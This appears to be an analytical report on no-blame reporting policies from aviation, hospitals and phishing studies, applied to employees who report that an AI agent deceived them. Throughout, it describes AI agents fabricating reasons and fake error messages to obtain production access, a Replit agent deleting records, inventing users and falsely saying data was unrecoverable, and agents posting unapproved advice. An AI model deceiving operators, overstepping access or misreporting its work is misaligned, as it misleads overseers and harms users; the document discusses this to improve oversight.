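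The most dramatic figures come from Denmark. Safety specialists often repeat that air traffic reports there rose from about 15 a year to 980 after a law passed in 2001. The law promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment, but it also made reporting compulsory, which gave controllers another reason to report. The two totals also may not cover the same kinds of event. If the 15 were all serious incidents and the 980 included minor ones, much of the rise would reflect a wider definition. The Danish case is good evidence that a package of reforms can greatly increase reporting, but it doesn't show how much of the 65-fold increase was due to immunity.

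EU Regulation 376/2014 also combines a duty to report with protection. Aviation staff must report listed events within 72 hours and may report others voluntarily. Subject to national criminal law, authorities may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they know about only from a report. Employers may not use a report to penalise the reporter or anyone it names, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and adopt its own just-culture rules, and employees can complain to a national body if an employer breaks the protections.

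The EU's approach deals directly with the employer, and an AI operator has more reason to fear their employer than a regulator. It has not ended doubts about reporting. *Investigating Reporting Culture*, a study of UK pilots prompted partly by the regulation's start in November 2015, describes concern at both the UK regulator and the pilots' union that pilots were under-reporting some events.

### The same waiver, but fewer reports

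A formal waiver does not seem to be enough to make people report readily, since some of the groups it covers appear to report far less than others. Norman adjusted ASRS counts for the size of each occupation and estimated under-reporting at roughly 96% among maintenance workers, 50% among controllers and 32% among dispatchers, who help plan and oversee flights. These estimates appear to use pilots as the standard, and pilots may simply encounter more reportable events, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap for maintenance workers.

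Norman then surveyed about 400 people in US commercial aviation and interviewed some at length. Maintenance workers and controllers said their reporting programmes were punitive or seemed so. Thirty or more technicians may work on an aircraft during heavy maintenance, but one person signs the document that returns it to service. An operator who approves the work of several AI agents is in a similar position, since the log has only the operator's name but others did most of the work.

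Fairness did not fully explain willingness to report, either, since controllers were fairly willing to report despite giving their workplaces low scores for just culture. All the groups complained that they heard nothing after reporting. One controller pulled the recordings and reviewed the event himself before submitting anything, because he did not trust the review committee to tell him what it found. The lack of feedback frustrated people much less where they thought their organisation had a just culture.

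ASRS gave reporters feedback from the start. Reynard says every reporter got back the stamped strip with two blank forms, a letter of thanks and the latest safety newsletter, sometimes with a personal note from the analyst. He expected most people to stop reporting if they saw no results. Comparing reporting before and after a waiver can therefore isolate the waiver's effect only if the feedback stays the same, which it did not in any of the aviation examples.

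### Weaker results in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed the idea of just culture from aviation, but many of their staff do not trust it. *Just culture* (Paradiso and Sweeney, 2019) cites a 2018 survey of 630 US hospitals in which more than half of staff thought that their reports counted against them and that mistakes stayed in their personnel files.

Paradiso and Sweeney invited about 1,500 nurses and 80 nurse leaders to take an anonymous survey at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Brooklyn that believed it had a just culture. Of those who responded, 91.7% of leaders and 60.4% of nurses agreed that employees received a fair and objective follow-up after an event. Most nurses (83.6%) said that staff involved in an event feared disciplinary action. Executives and employees were similarly divided in WRITER's survey about AI.

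The more relevant result is that nurses and leaders with more trust were somewhat more likely to say that employees would report their own mistakes when these could have harmed a patient but did not (a correlation of 0.275). For mistakes that did cause harm, the correlation was 0.157, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although Paradiso and Sweeney mark it as significant. The hospital required staff to report actual incidents but not near misses, so trust may have mattered more where people had a choice. That would be encouraging for the reporting of AI manipulation, because many of the most useful reports would concern false reasons that had not yet led to damage.

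This evidence is still thin. Only 185 people replied, and the researchers discarded 24 incomplete surveys. Respondents said what employees would do, not what they themselves had done, and people who generally think well of their hospital may give favourable answers about both trust and reporting. A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether trust leads to reporting or good experiences of reporting lead to trust.

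The study offers a plausible reason why the policy had not convinced the nurses. Every plan to correct a problem included retraining them, even when investigators blamed the system. After a patient locked himself in a bathroom, the hospital taught all its clinical nursing staff to pick five types of lock instead of fitting doorknobs that opened easily from outside. Nurses could see retraining as a punishment, as the airline pilots had. An AI deployer would make the same mistake if it responded to the engineer's report by sending every engineer on a course about manipulation and leaving the agent unchanged.

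Edwards (2018) studied a much larger group of institutions in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*. Most of the hospitals surveyed had adopted just culture, but Edwards found little sign that it had improved quality or safety. The study did not randomly assign hospitals to adopt the policy, and those that said they had adopted it may have done anything from putting up a poster to making thorough reforms. The result is still a reason not to assume that a written policy will do much by itself.

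### The conviction of a nurse

An employer can promise not to punish staff who report mistakes, but a prosecutor can still charge them. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake to the hospital. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

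The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting medical errors could discourage nurses from reporting them. This fear is reasonable, since nurses across the country heard about the case, and many would have known that the nurse had admitted her error. But nurses saying they feel less safe would not prove that they report less. To test the prediction, researchers would have to compare reports before and after the verdict with an independent measure of how many errors occurred. Otherwise, a fall in reports might mean fewer errors, and a steady number of reports might mean that errors rose but the additional ones went unreported.

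ASRS openly excludes crimes from its protection, so it doesn't promise reporters more than it can deliver. Few operators who approve an AI agent's request will risk prosecution, but some supervise systems in hospitals or power stations, where a bad approval could kill someone. Before these operators report, their employers should tell them that a waiver covers only the company's own penalties.

### The shortage of controlled evidence

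None of these aviation and hospital schemes assigned protection at random, so even if their figures are accurate, reports might have risen for other reasons, such as easier forms, a trusted recipient, a legal duty or better feedback. Evidence that just culture reduces harm is even harder to find, because an organisation that receives more reports may only be learning about harm that was already there.

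Airlines could have tested whether ASAP increases reporting by introducing it at some bases before others and comparing the number of reports at each. Its effect on accidents is harder to test. Supporters can fairly say that a regulator could hardly offer immunity to only half the country's pilots, and that fatal accidents are too rare to reveal a modest benefit.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outside researchers to see whether a change in policy was followed by a change in reporting. NASA destroys the original reports, and the FAA treats individual airlines' reporting figures as protected data. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping totals for each team and deleting the names.

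There is controlled evidence from outside these workplaces. Bigoni and colleagues' cartel experiment supports the basic claim that people respond to leniency, though its players were anonymous and did not have to face colleagues.

Supporters also point to hazards that reports have helped to fix. NASA told GAO that feedback on its safety alerts indicated corrective action in about 60% of cases. This is a strong argument for collecting and acting on reports, but it doesn't show whether the waiver led more people to report.

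For a company that deploys AI systems, the best argument for a waiver may be that the company gives up little, since it would seldom have discovered the engineer's approval and so would rarely have imposed a penalty. The company is also in a better position than the FAA to run a proper trial. It could give the waiver to a random half of its teams, keep the form, the recipient and the feedback the same for everyone, and compare the number of reports from each half. Several companies would probably have to run the trial together, because few have enough teams to detect a small difference and engineers talk to each other.

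## Where should protection end when someone says the AI misled them?

A company that promises not to punish people who report has to decide what the promise leaves out. Without exceptions, a careless employee can avoid consequences by blaming the AI, but if the exceptions are too broad, people who made an honest mistake will stay silent.

There is some weak evidence for both problems. Healthcare Risk Management's *'Just culture' model called better, allows discipline for reckless behavior* describes a survey of risk managers at 30 US hospitals, 80% of which had policies against punishing errors. In the survey, 45% said the "blame-free" label had complicated accountability, and 31% said it had not. Some said that staff ignored rules because they expected no discipline. These were managers' impressions, and the consultants who presented the survey were recommending just culture as the alternative.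 For the opposite problem, *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (Dekker, 2009) cites a 50% drop in incident reports after prosecutors charged Dutch air traffic controllers over a near miss.

The engineer who gave the coding agent access to the production servers could have been careful or hasty. The careful engineer doubted the agent's reason and asked for proof, and the agent made up a convincing error message. The hasty engineer pressed "Yes" without reading the request. Both learn the next day that the tests never needed the access.

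### Would a colleague have done the same?

James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, thought that at least 90% of unsafe acts were probably blameless. But Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, rejected a blanket amnesty, because employees would not find it credible and would think it unjust. He proposed a sequence of questions for finding the few acts that deserve blame:

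1. Did the person intend both the act and its bad result? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Had they taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs?
3. Did they knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct?
4. Would someone with similar qualifications and experience probably have done the same?
5. If not, does poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference?

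The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. Someone who fails it despite adequate training may have been negligent. Someone who knowingly broke a good procedure may have been reckless. If the procedure was unworkable, however, Reason calls the breach a "system-induced violation" and attributes the problem mainly to the organisation.

The careful engineer passes easily, since most colleagues would have believed the error message. The result for the hasty engineer depends on the workplace. If the company requires staff to read every request and they receive ten a day, the engineer broke a workable rule, but at 300 a day the rule may be impossible to follow. If there is no rule, the result depends on whether colleagues read their requests.

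The main weakness of the substitution test is that it measures what colleagues normally do, which may be unsafe. On a team where everybody approves requests unread, everybody passes. Reason could fairly reply that punishing one person for a team's habit would not end the habit. But passing the test doesn't encourage anyone to start reading the requests either, so the company has to change how it handles approvals.

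Colleagues who know that the agent's reason was false may also overestimate how suspicious they would have been. A company that saved the request could reduce this bias by showing it to ten other engineers, mixed in with genuine requests, and counting how many approve it. They would probably read more carefully than usual during a test, so if most still approved it, that would be strong evidence in the engineer's favour.

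British Airways put a similar standard into its orders to flight crew. The airline would consider discipline only if an employee took action or risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. Reason notes that crews' safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, although the scheme was new in 1990, so reports might have increased anyway.

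### Mistakes, shortcuts and recklessness

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into US health care, sorts behaviour by the choice a person made. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he describes human error as inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is acceptable, such as a nurse skipping the second identity check because they know the patient. Reckless behaviour means choosing to endanger others, as a drunk driver does. Marx would punish recklessness and coach people out of at-risk behaviour, but he would not let anyone who kept choosing to endanger patients stay.

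He would also ignore the outcome. A surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check should face the same response whether or not the operation goes wrong. An engineer could therefore report a false reason straight away, without fearing a larger penalty if the agent later deleted something.

On Marx's account, the careful engineer made at most a human error. The hasty engineer's behaviour was at-risk if approving requests had become routine, and reckless if they approved the request knowing that this agent invented reasons. Both engineers may also have told the agent to stop asking for permission. That is a separate choice, and even the careful engineer took a shortcut if they checked one reason and then gave up all later checks.

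Marx concedes that the boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour shifts with what an organisation tolerates. He says that everyone would call a doctor reckless for not scrubbing before surgery, but doctors on their rounds follow hand-hygiene standards only about half the time and nobody disciplines them. An employer could similarly let staff approve requests unread for a year, then call it reckless when one goes wrong. Marx argues that an organisation that declares something reckless must act on it consistently, or employees will see that it doesn't mean it. He also found that hospital staff judged the same hygiene lapse very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse committed it.

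Even Marx's categories have changed, from four in 2001, including negligence and knowing violations, to five in 2019, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021). ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* warns that leaders often define the terms correctly while their personnel policies still discipline people unjustly. Employees would learn more from a few published decisions about real approvals than from the definitions.

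### Who decides?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that an act becomes culpable only when people later describe it that way. Definitions of negligence depend on phrases such as "reasonable care", which somebody has to interpret. Dekker cites a surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. People could also describe the deaths as a failure to check surgeons arriving from abroad, or as a staffing problem, since the surgeon testified that he had medical students helping him instead of regular junior staff. Each description leads to a different remedy, so Dekker thinks the choice of who decides what is culpable matters more than where they draw the line.

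This argument is particularly useful for AI because a manager who championed the coding agent has a reason to call the approval a user error, and so does the agent's supplier. Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the chain of command handle incidents, and that peers of the person involved help decide the consequences. A company could set up a small panel that includes an operator who uses the same agent and excludes whoever bought it.

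In the third edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker proposes restorative accountability as an alternative to retributive accountability. In the retributive approach, people ask which rule someone broke and what the penalty should be. In the restorative approach, they ask who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. The hasty engineer might explain that they stopped reading requests because nearly all were trivial, and the teammates who had to check the servers could say how that affected them. The engineer would then help with the repairs, and the company would have to reduce the number of requests. The careful engineer would mainly need support, and colleagues would need a warning about the fake error message.

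But someone still has to decide what to do about an employee who lies, or who agrees to change and doesn't. An engineer deciding whether to report also needs to know what is likely to happen, and a fair panel cannot tell them that until it has built up a record of decisions. The evidence for the restorative approach concerns benefits other than increased reporting. A 2022 study in Dekker's list of publications found that it improved the inclusion of those affected, the experience of staff involved in incidents and the quality of recommendations. In *Safety Reporting and Honest Disclosure*, Dekker also acknowledges that systematic evidence linking reporting, learning and safety is modest.

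All three approaches protect the careful engineer. The hasty engineer is a harder case because they never read the agent's reason, so it did not deceive them. If the company protects only people whom the AI misled, the hasty engineer will be tempted to say they read the request and believed it. The company would then think it had a persuasive agent, when its real problem was an approval step that people ignored.

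It would be better to make protection depend on a truthful report. Both engineers would qualify, and either would lose protection if they lied, just as airline staff who lie lose it under the US scheme. Some careless people would escape a penalty, but the company could limit this by reducing approval requests to a number people can read, then excluding anyone who keeps approving them unread.

### Should an employee who used a banned tool get a waiver?

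Suppose an analyst uploads a customer list to a chatbot the company has banned. The chatbot said it would delete the list after the session, but the analyst later learns that this was false. They can't report the false promise without admitting they used the chatbot.

Under Reason's questions, blame depends on whether the ban was workable. For *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 people in the US, the UK and Australia who work mostly on computers, and 38% said they used unapproved AI tools. Those who reported the biggest gains from AI often broke the rules because the official system was too slow, too narrow or too disconnected from their work. The company shares the blame if the approved tool could not handle the analyst's file, but not if the analyst just preferred the other tool's writing. Marx might call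 the upload at-risk behaviour, or reckless if the analyst knew it endangered customers. Dekker would start with the customers, since the upload may have hurt them.

Aviation offers little precedent for a waiver here, because the FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations and the analyst chose the tool deliberately. Nobody seems to have tested an amnesty for users of banned AI tools. An amnesty could allow the company to warn customers about an upload it would otherwise be unlikely to discover, but employees might treat the ban as optional and plan to confess only if something went wrong.

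A limited waiver would answer most of that objection. The company could waive the first breach if the analyst reports it before anyone else discovers it, hands over the conversation and stops using the banned tool. It could refuse to waive a second breach once it has provided a workable alternative, and exclude anyone who uploaded data for private gain. Colleagues who put up with the slow official tool may still resent the waiver, which is another reason to fix that tool. On balance, the company should waive the first breach, because otherwise it probably won't hear about the banned tool or the false promise.

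### Using the AI as a scapegoat

Employers have some reason to worry about false excuses. Hinds and colleagues found that 28% of workers had blamed AI for their own mistakes. When AI-generated work failed, 40% blamed the AI and 29% admitted it was their own fault. These figures are self-reported and come from the research institute of Glean, which sells AI software to companies.

The 28% is the share of workers who have ever done this, not the share of complaints about AI that are false. Not everyone in the 40% is making excuses, since AI systems do fail. But the survey shows that blaming AI is already a familiar excuse, so a company can't simply accept every claim.

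The way a company describes its AI may affect how much people blame it. Working with researchers from the consulting firm BCG, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then analysed an experiment with 813 of them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers told some that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that it was a human employee called Alex.

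Across all the managers, the labels made no significant difference to any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, as 23% of those surveyed said theirs did. In this group, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had these effects:

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | down 0.07, or 16% |
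| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | up 22 points, or 44% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

The human label did not produce this pattern. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that after an AI error, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) makes the finding sound broader than it was. It says managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labeled an employee, but doesn't mention that the effects appeared only in one group. If that group made up 23% of the 813 participants, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label, so the estimates are imprecise. The managers were also dividing up responsibility in an exercise, with no real mistakes of their own to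 explain away. The study is better evidence that a label can make people check AI work less carefully than that people lie about AI. Still, a company that gives its AI agent a name and a job title should state which person is responsible for the agent's work.

### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite injustice is to blame the nearest human for a system's failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that the person absorbs blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of an impact.

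The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes a March 2026 incident that began when an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval. An employee followed its incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

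Meta's spokesperson said that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened "Had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". This is probably true, but it leaves out other causes. Someone had set up an agent that could post advice without approval, and Meta's systems let one employee's change expose the data. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), by contrast, attributes the exposure to the agent in its title.

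The Verge does not report that Meta punished the employee, and wrong advice is not necessarily manipulation. But Meta staff who read that statement could reasonably expect the company to blame them if they reported that they had followed an agent's bad advice.

Amazon gave a similar explanation for a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that attributed the disruption to the company's coding agent. Amazon disputed this and said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It then required a second person to review access to production systems. If the access settings would have let any engineer cause the same disruption, the engineer responsible would probably pass the substitution test, and the new review is a better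 response than blaming them.

AIhub adds that people in the crumple zone also prevent many failures by correcting the system's mistakes, but the system gets the credit. A panel judging the engineer should therefore check how many bad requests the engineer had refused before approving this one.

### What transcripts can settle

A saved transcript can protect an employee from unfair blame and expose a false excuse. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an investor who was building software with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted 1,206 records and invented about 4,000 fake users to cover the damage. It then falsely told the investor that the data could not be recovered. In a case like this, the transcript shows what the agent said and recovering the data proves it wrong, so nobody has to rely on the user's account.

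The careful engineer's transcript would show the request for proof and the fake error message, while the hasty engineer's might show that they approved a long request within two seconds. That suggests they didn't read it, but they might have recognised it at once if they had seen the same request that morning. The panel should ask the engineer to explain the transcript before deciding.

People may fear handing over the AI transcript more than making the report. The transcript could reveal 20 other approvals they gave without reading, complaints about a manager or something personal they told the AI. Dekker describes the aftermath of a 1995 airliner crash near Palmerston North, New Zealand, that killed four people. The pilots survived and faced manslaughter charges, and investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors. Pilots sued to stop the police from using it. When they lost,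 pilots began disabling their recorders, and the country eventually changed the law to restrict the use of recordings. Office workers may not be able to switch off an AI agent's logs, but they can move their work to a private AI account.

Reason explains that British Airways scanned the recorded data from every flight for unsafe events. Technical managers discussed the serious ones with pilots' union representatives each month. If an event was serious enough, the union representative spoke to the crew and kept their names from management. A company could similarly let a staff representative hold the transcripts, read only the part relevant to the report and pass on the agent's words without the engineer's name. The security team could still withdraw the agent's access immediately.

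Dekker warns that protecting reporters can keep information from people with a right to it, such as patients and their families. If the agent exposed customers' data, the company should tell them what the agent did and what the company has changed in response. It can do this without identifying the engineer.

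## Do rewards, penalties and simulated attacks change reporting?

Many employers reward good security behaviour and penalise mistakes. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, surveyed people who run security awareness programmes and found that over 90% of their organisations used sanctions. These included telling the employee's line manager (63%), issuing disciplinary warnings (42%), reducing someone's access (32%) and naming and shaming people (15%). Rewards were also common, including certificates (63%), public recognition (63%) and gifts (49%).

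An engineer who has approved an agent's request could see that list of sanctions as a reason to keep quiet. Most research on sanctions measures how many people click on fake emails, not how many report them, so it is hard to establish whether sanctions discourage reporting.

### A box of chocolates

Lain, Jost and colleagues, who ran the 15-month phishing study, later tested both a prize and a threat in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). They worked with a company in Switzerland and randomly picked 4,554 of its roughly 60,000 employees. Between August and October 2021, the company sent each of them three fake phishing emails at least two weeks apart. The emails linked to a page that asked for their work password, and anyone who entered one failed the test. The employees did not know they were in a study.

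The researchers split employees into nine groups of about 500 people, combining three approaches to training with three approaches to motivation. After a failure, employees saw a training page immediately, got an email about it the next morning, or got no training. The company also promised some employees a prize for correctly reporting a phishing email, threatened others with consequences if they kept failing, and did neither for the rest.

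The prize was a box of chocolates, which the company announced by email at the start and sent out in weekly batches. All the employees already had a reporting button in their email program. The promise of chocolates made no significant difference to how many emails people reported, whether or not they also received training. People eligible for the prize did not increase their reporting more than the others did, and they were no more accurate.

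Lain and colleagues then interviewed 25 volunteers, and only a few knew about the prize. Some had found out because colleagues posted pictures of their chocolates on social media. The low awareness might explain the result, although the interviewees came from different groups and the company had never promised many of them anything. Almost all said that a prize would not influence them, and one objected, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing".

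### Would a larger prize work?

Lain and colleagues accept that money might have worked better than chocolates. The earlier example of the engineer gives a rough idea of how much would be needed. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery and a full waiver, the loss from reporting was still 1 more than the loss from silence, so a reward worth slightly more than 1 would make reporting the better choice. If losing the job, which counted as 100, costs the engineer about a year's pay, then 1 is two or three days' pay. That is much more than the price of a box of chocolates, but less than companies often pay outsiders for finding a serious flaw in their software.

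Laboratory evidence suggests that financial rewards increase reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) found that rewards made people significantly more likely to report law-breaking. They found no substantial weakening of motives that depend on what others will think, although a common objection to payment is that it weakens people's other reasons for doing the right thing. However, their participants were reporting someone else's wrongdoing, not admitting a mistake of their own. In the cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, players who reported also incriminated themselves. They reported much more often when they could earn a reward, though some formed cartels just to collect it.

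A deployer that paid for every report would get a lot of trivial ones. It could instead pay only for reports of statements that it can verify were false and that changed somebody's decision.

Some people will report without being paid, such as the keen reporters described by Burda and colleagues, who mostly wanted to protect others. The case for paying people is stronger when they would otherwise hide a mistake, but the Swiss experiment included no separate analysis of this group.

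### Public credit and false alarms

Other researchers have had more success with incentives. In *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification* (2022), Jensen, Wright and colleagues ran three experiments in a simulated workplace, testing rewards, punishments and public credit for reports. Combining all three gave the best balance between accurate and widespread reporting, but displaying the incentives publicly could also lead to more false alarms.

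In the punishment-only version of the experiments in *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification*, people were penalised for incorrect reports and got nothing for correct ones, according to a note to the paper. The experiments therefore don't support punishing people who fall for a trick.

In 2017, three of the same researchers, Jensen, Durcikova and Wright, published figures from a smaller experiment in *Combating Phishing Attacks*. They had 104 students play an intern who manages a software executive's inbox. The students had 30 minutes to deal with 26 emails, five of which were phishing. A security policy required them to report phishing, but the researchers told them their other work came first. Everyone in a session could see a message board that listed the reported emails. Depending on the group, the board also named the first person to report each email, gave the security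 team's verdict after 90 seconds, or did both.

| What the board added | Students | Phishing emails reported (of 5) | Other emails wrongly reported (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 3.48 | 2.12 |
| Name of first reporter | 30 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Verdict | 25 | 2.68 | 2.04 |
| Name and verdict | 24 | 3.54 | 2.96 |

Students who could get public credit said they were more motivated to report. But students who got credit without a verdict caught fewer phishing emails than those with the plain board, which offered neither. Students who got both did about as well as those with the plain board. The differences in false alarms were not statistically significant. All but four of the students reported something, so the experiment is better evidence of how accurately willing people report than of how to persuade reluctant ones.

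False alarms would matter more in a real workplace, where a much smaller share of messages is deceptive. Students who saw both names and verdicts reported about 14% of the harmless emails and about 71% of the phishing ones. If operators reported requests from AI agents at the same rates, and one request in a thousand was deceptive, the company would receive about 200 false alarms for every correct report.

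Penalising incorrect reports would be a mistake for a company in that position. The engineer already risks a penalty for approving the request and cannot be sure that the agent's reason was false. A second penalty for being wrong would give them another reason to say nothing. The company would do better to narrow what it asks people to report.

Public credit also suits bystanders better than people reporting their own mistakes. An engineer who reports approving something they shouldn't have probably does not want their name on a leaderboard. An earlier summary of the project, *Building the Human Firewall* by Jensen, Durcikova and Wright (2015), links public notification to more anxiety as well as more motivation. It also found that leaderboards worked better when they focused on the messages rather than on individuals. A deployer could therefore publish the agent's false claim without naming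 who reported it, which would also warn other operators.

### Warnings and lost pay

The threat in the Swiss experiment was mild. An employee who failed a test for the first time received an email the next morning warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. If they failed again, a second email gave them a week to complete it. The company copied both emails to the employee's manager, who had to check that the employee did the training.

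Lain and colleagues looked at how often people who had failed at least one test went on to fail others:

| Group | People who failed a test | Failed two | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 136 of 529 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate training page only | 151 of 500 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Neither | 127 of 510 | 23.6% | 7.9% |

The warnings clearly reduced repeat failures, but the threat may not be the reason, because the warnings also told people that they had failed. People who got neither warnings nor training never learned this. The training page told people that they had failed without threatening them, and the number of failures did not differ significantly between the page and the warnings, although the warned group clicked on fewer links. Almost all the interviewees who had seen the training page said they had not gone through it, and several closed it once they realised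 that the email was a test. Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefited from the reminder rather than the content. A company could probably get much of the benefit by privately telling people that they had failed.

CREST tested a harsher penalty in a laboratory. Some participants who fell for a fake email lost performance pay, some had to take a mandatory course, and others saw only a brief training message. All three measures made people less likely to fall for phishing. But people considered the lost pay unfair, and it increased their anxiety and mental workload. The mandatory course had the same drawbacks and also made people worse at their other tasks. CREST recommends the brief message, which had none of these drawbacks.

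### Does punishment make people report less?

Neither experiment answers this question. Lain and colleagues analysed reporting only for the groups with the prize, so we don't know whether the warnings led people to report more or less. CREST argues that people who fear punishment are unlikely to report quickly, if at all. This is plausible, but CREST acknowledges that researchers had not directly tested some of the claims about the harm done by phishing tests. It also doesn't list reporting among the outcomes of its own experiment.

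The Swiss company may already have the data to test the idea. It recorded every report, and six of the nine groups saw no training page when they failed. In those groups, 770 people entered a password at least once without immediately learning that it was a test. Some may have become suspicious later that day and incriminated themselves by pressing the reporting button. The researchers could count these reports and check whether people who had already received a warning made fewer of them.

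Even then, the result might understate the problem for AI, because employees who have received one warning know that the company can see who fails its phishing tests. A penalty that has little effect on their reports could still stop an engineer from reporting a mistake that the company has not noticed.

Punishment may also lead people to avoid situations where they could get caught. Infosecurity Magazine's *To Reward, or Not to Reward* describes its writer's survey of organisations that used punishments to encourage reporting. The vast majority of users said they had changed how they used email. Many avoided opening it at certain times of day or waited for people to resend requests, and some forwarded work emails to unauthorised devices. This is one consultant-style account without detailed figures, but operators could easily do something similar by switching to private AI accounts.

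The better evidence comes from outside phishing. Leniency greatly increased reporting in the cartel experiment, and Dekker's example of the Dutch air traffic controllers suggests a similar effect. Punishing people who report their own mistakes therefore probably reduces reporting, though this evidence doesn't show by how much. Punishing people who conceal a mistake could instead make them more willing to report, if those who come forward are treated leniently.

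### Bonuses for having no incidents

An employer can also penalise reporting without meaning to. Some companies pay a bonus to teams that go a set period without a recorded injury. The bonus is meant to make people careful, but a worker can also protect it by not reporting a sprained wrist. Vijayan's laboratory workers gave zero-incident targets as one of their reasons for staying silent.

Such a bonus could cancel out a waiver. Suppose the engineer's company has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the approval and waives the whole penalty for anyone who reports. The engineer's expected loss is 2 from reporting and 10 from staying silent, so reporting is better. Now suppose everyone on the team loses a bonus worth 5 if there is an AI incident that quarter, and the engineer counts their colleagues' anger as a further loss of 5. The expected loss from reporting rises to 12. The expected loss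 from silence rises only to 11, because the engineer loses the bonus and the colleagues' goodwill only if the company finds out. Staying silent is now better for the engineer, even though the company would not punish them for the approval if they reported it.

The problem should be worst for incidents that are easy to hide. A near miss or an AI agent's false reason is much easier for a team to conceal than a broken leg. If a company pays such a bonus and reports of minor incidents fall while reports of serious ones stay level, it has reason to suspect that people have stopped reporting the minor ones.

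Deployers could create the same incentive without paying a bonus, for example by judging managers on how few AI incidents their departments have. Managers with such a target have a reason to discourage reports, whatever the official policy is. Judging them on how quickly they deal with the reports they receive would be safer.

### Repeat clickers and keen reporters

Employers often reserve their harshest penalties for people who fail several phishing tests. This makes more sense if repeated clicking is a habit people have picked up than if it comes from their job or temperament. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records from a large research university that sent 17 fake phishing campaigns to 19,341 staff between June 2016 and February 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%.

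People who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Clicking may have made another click more likely, perhaps because nothing bad happened. Or some people may click often anyway, such as a clerk who opens invoices all day.

Hydari and colleagues made two corrections. They weighted the data so that people who clicked and people who did not had similar histories of clicking and reporting. They also adjusted for lasting differences between people, using details such as their department, type of job and whether they clicked on their first test. Without either correction, a click appeared to raise the chance of clicking on the next email by 11.6 percentage points. This estimate fell to 1.4 points with only the adjustment for lasting differences, and to 7.1 with both corrections. The researchers treat these two figures as the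 plausible limits of the true effect.

They also suggest that lasting differences between people may account for 85–90% of the apparent habit at the lower limit, but only about 39% at the upper limit. The university did not penalise anyone for clicking, although its security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who did so persistently. If lasting differences explain most repeat clicking, those penalties would do little to change behaviour and would keep falling on the same people, who will also most often have a mistake to report.

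Reporting was even more concentrated. People who reported one email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. Hydari and colleagues did not determine how much of this gap was due to habit. If making one report leads people to make more, a company should focus on getting the first one, perhaps with a prize or a practice exercise. If the gap mostly reflects temperament, the same few people will keep reporting, and an operator misled by an agent may not be one of them.

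Asking people to report may help. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, and some of these pages explicitly asked them to report suspicious emails. This request roughly doubled the odds that someone who had clicked would report the next email, relative to people who had not clicked. Doubling the odds would raise a report rate of 5% to about 10%. The estimate does not correct for lasting differences between people, and the university did not assign the pages at random, so other features of those campaigns may explain some of the increase.

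Pages that explained how the email had played on emotions or mental shortcuts greatly reduced repeat clicking, more than the other pages did, but they were linked to odds of later reporting that were more than a third lower. A company that judges its training only by click rates could therefore choose a page that makes people report less.

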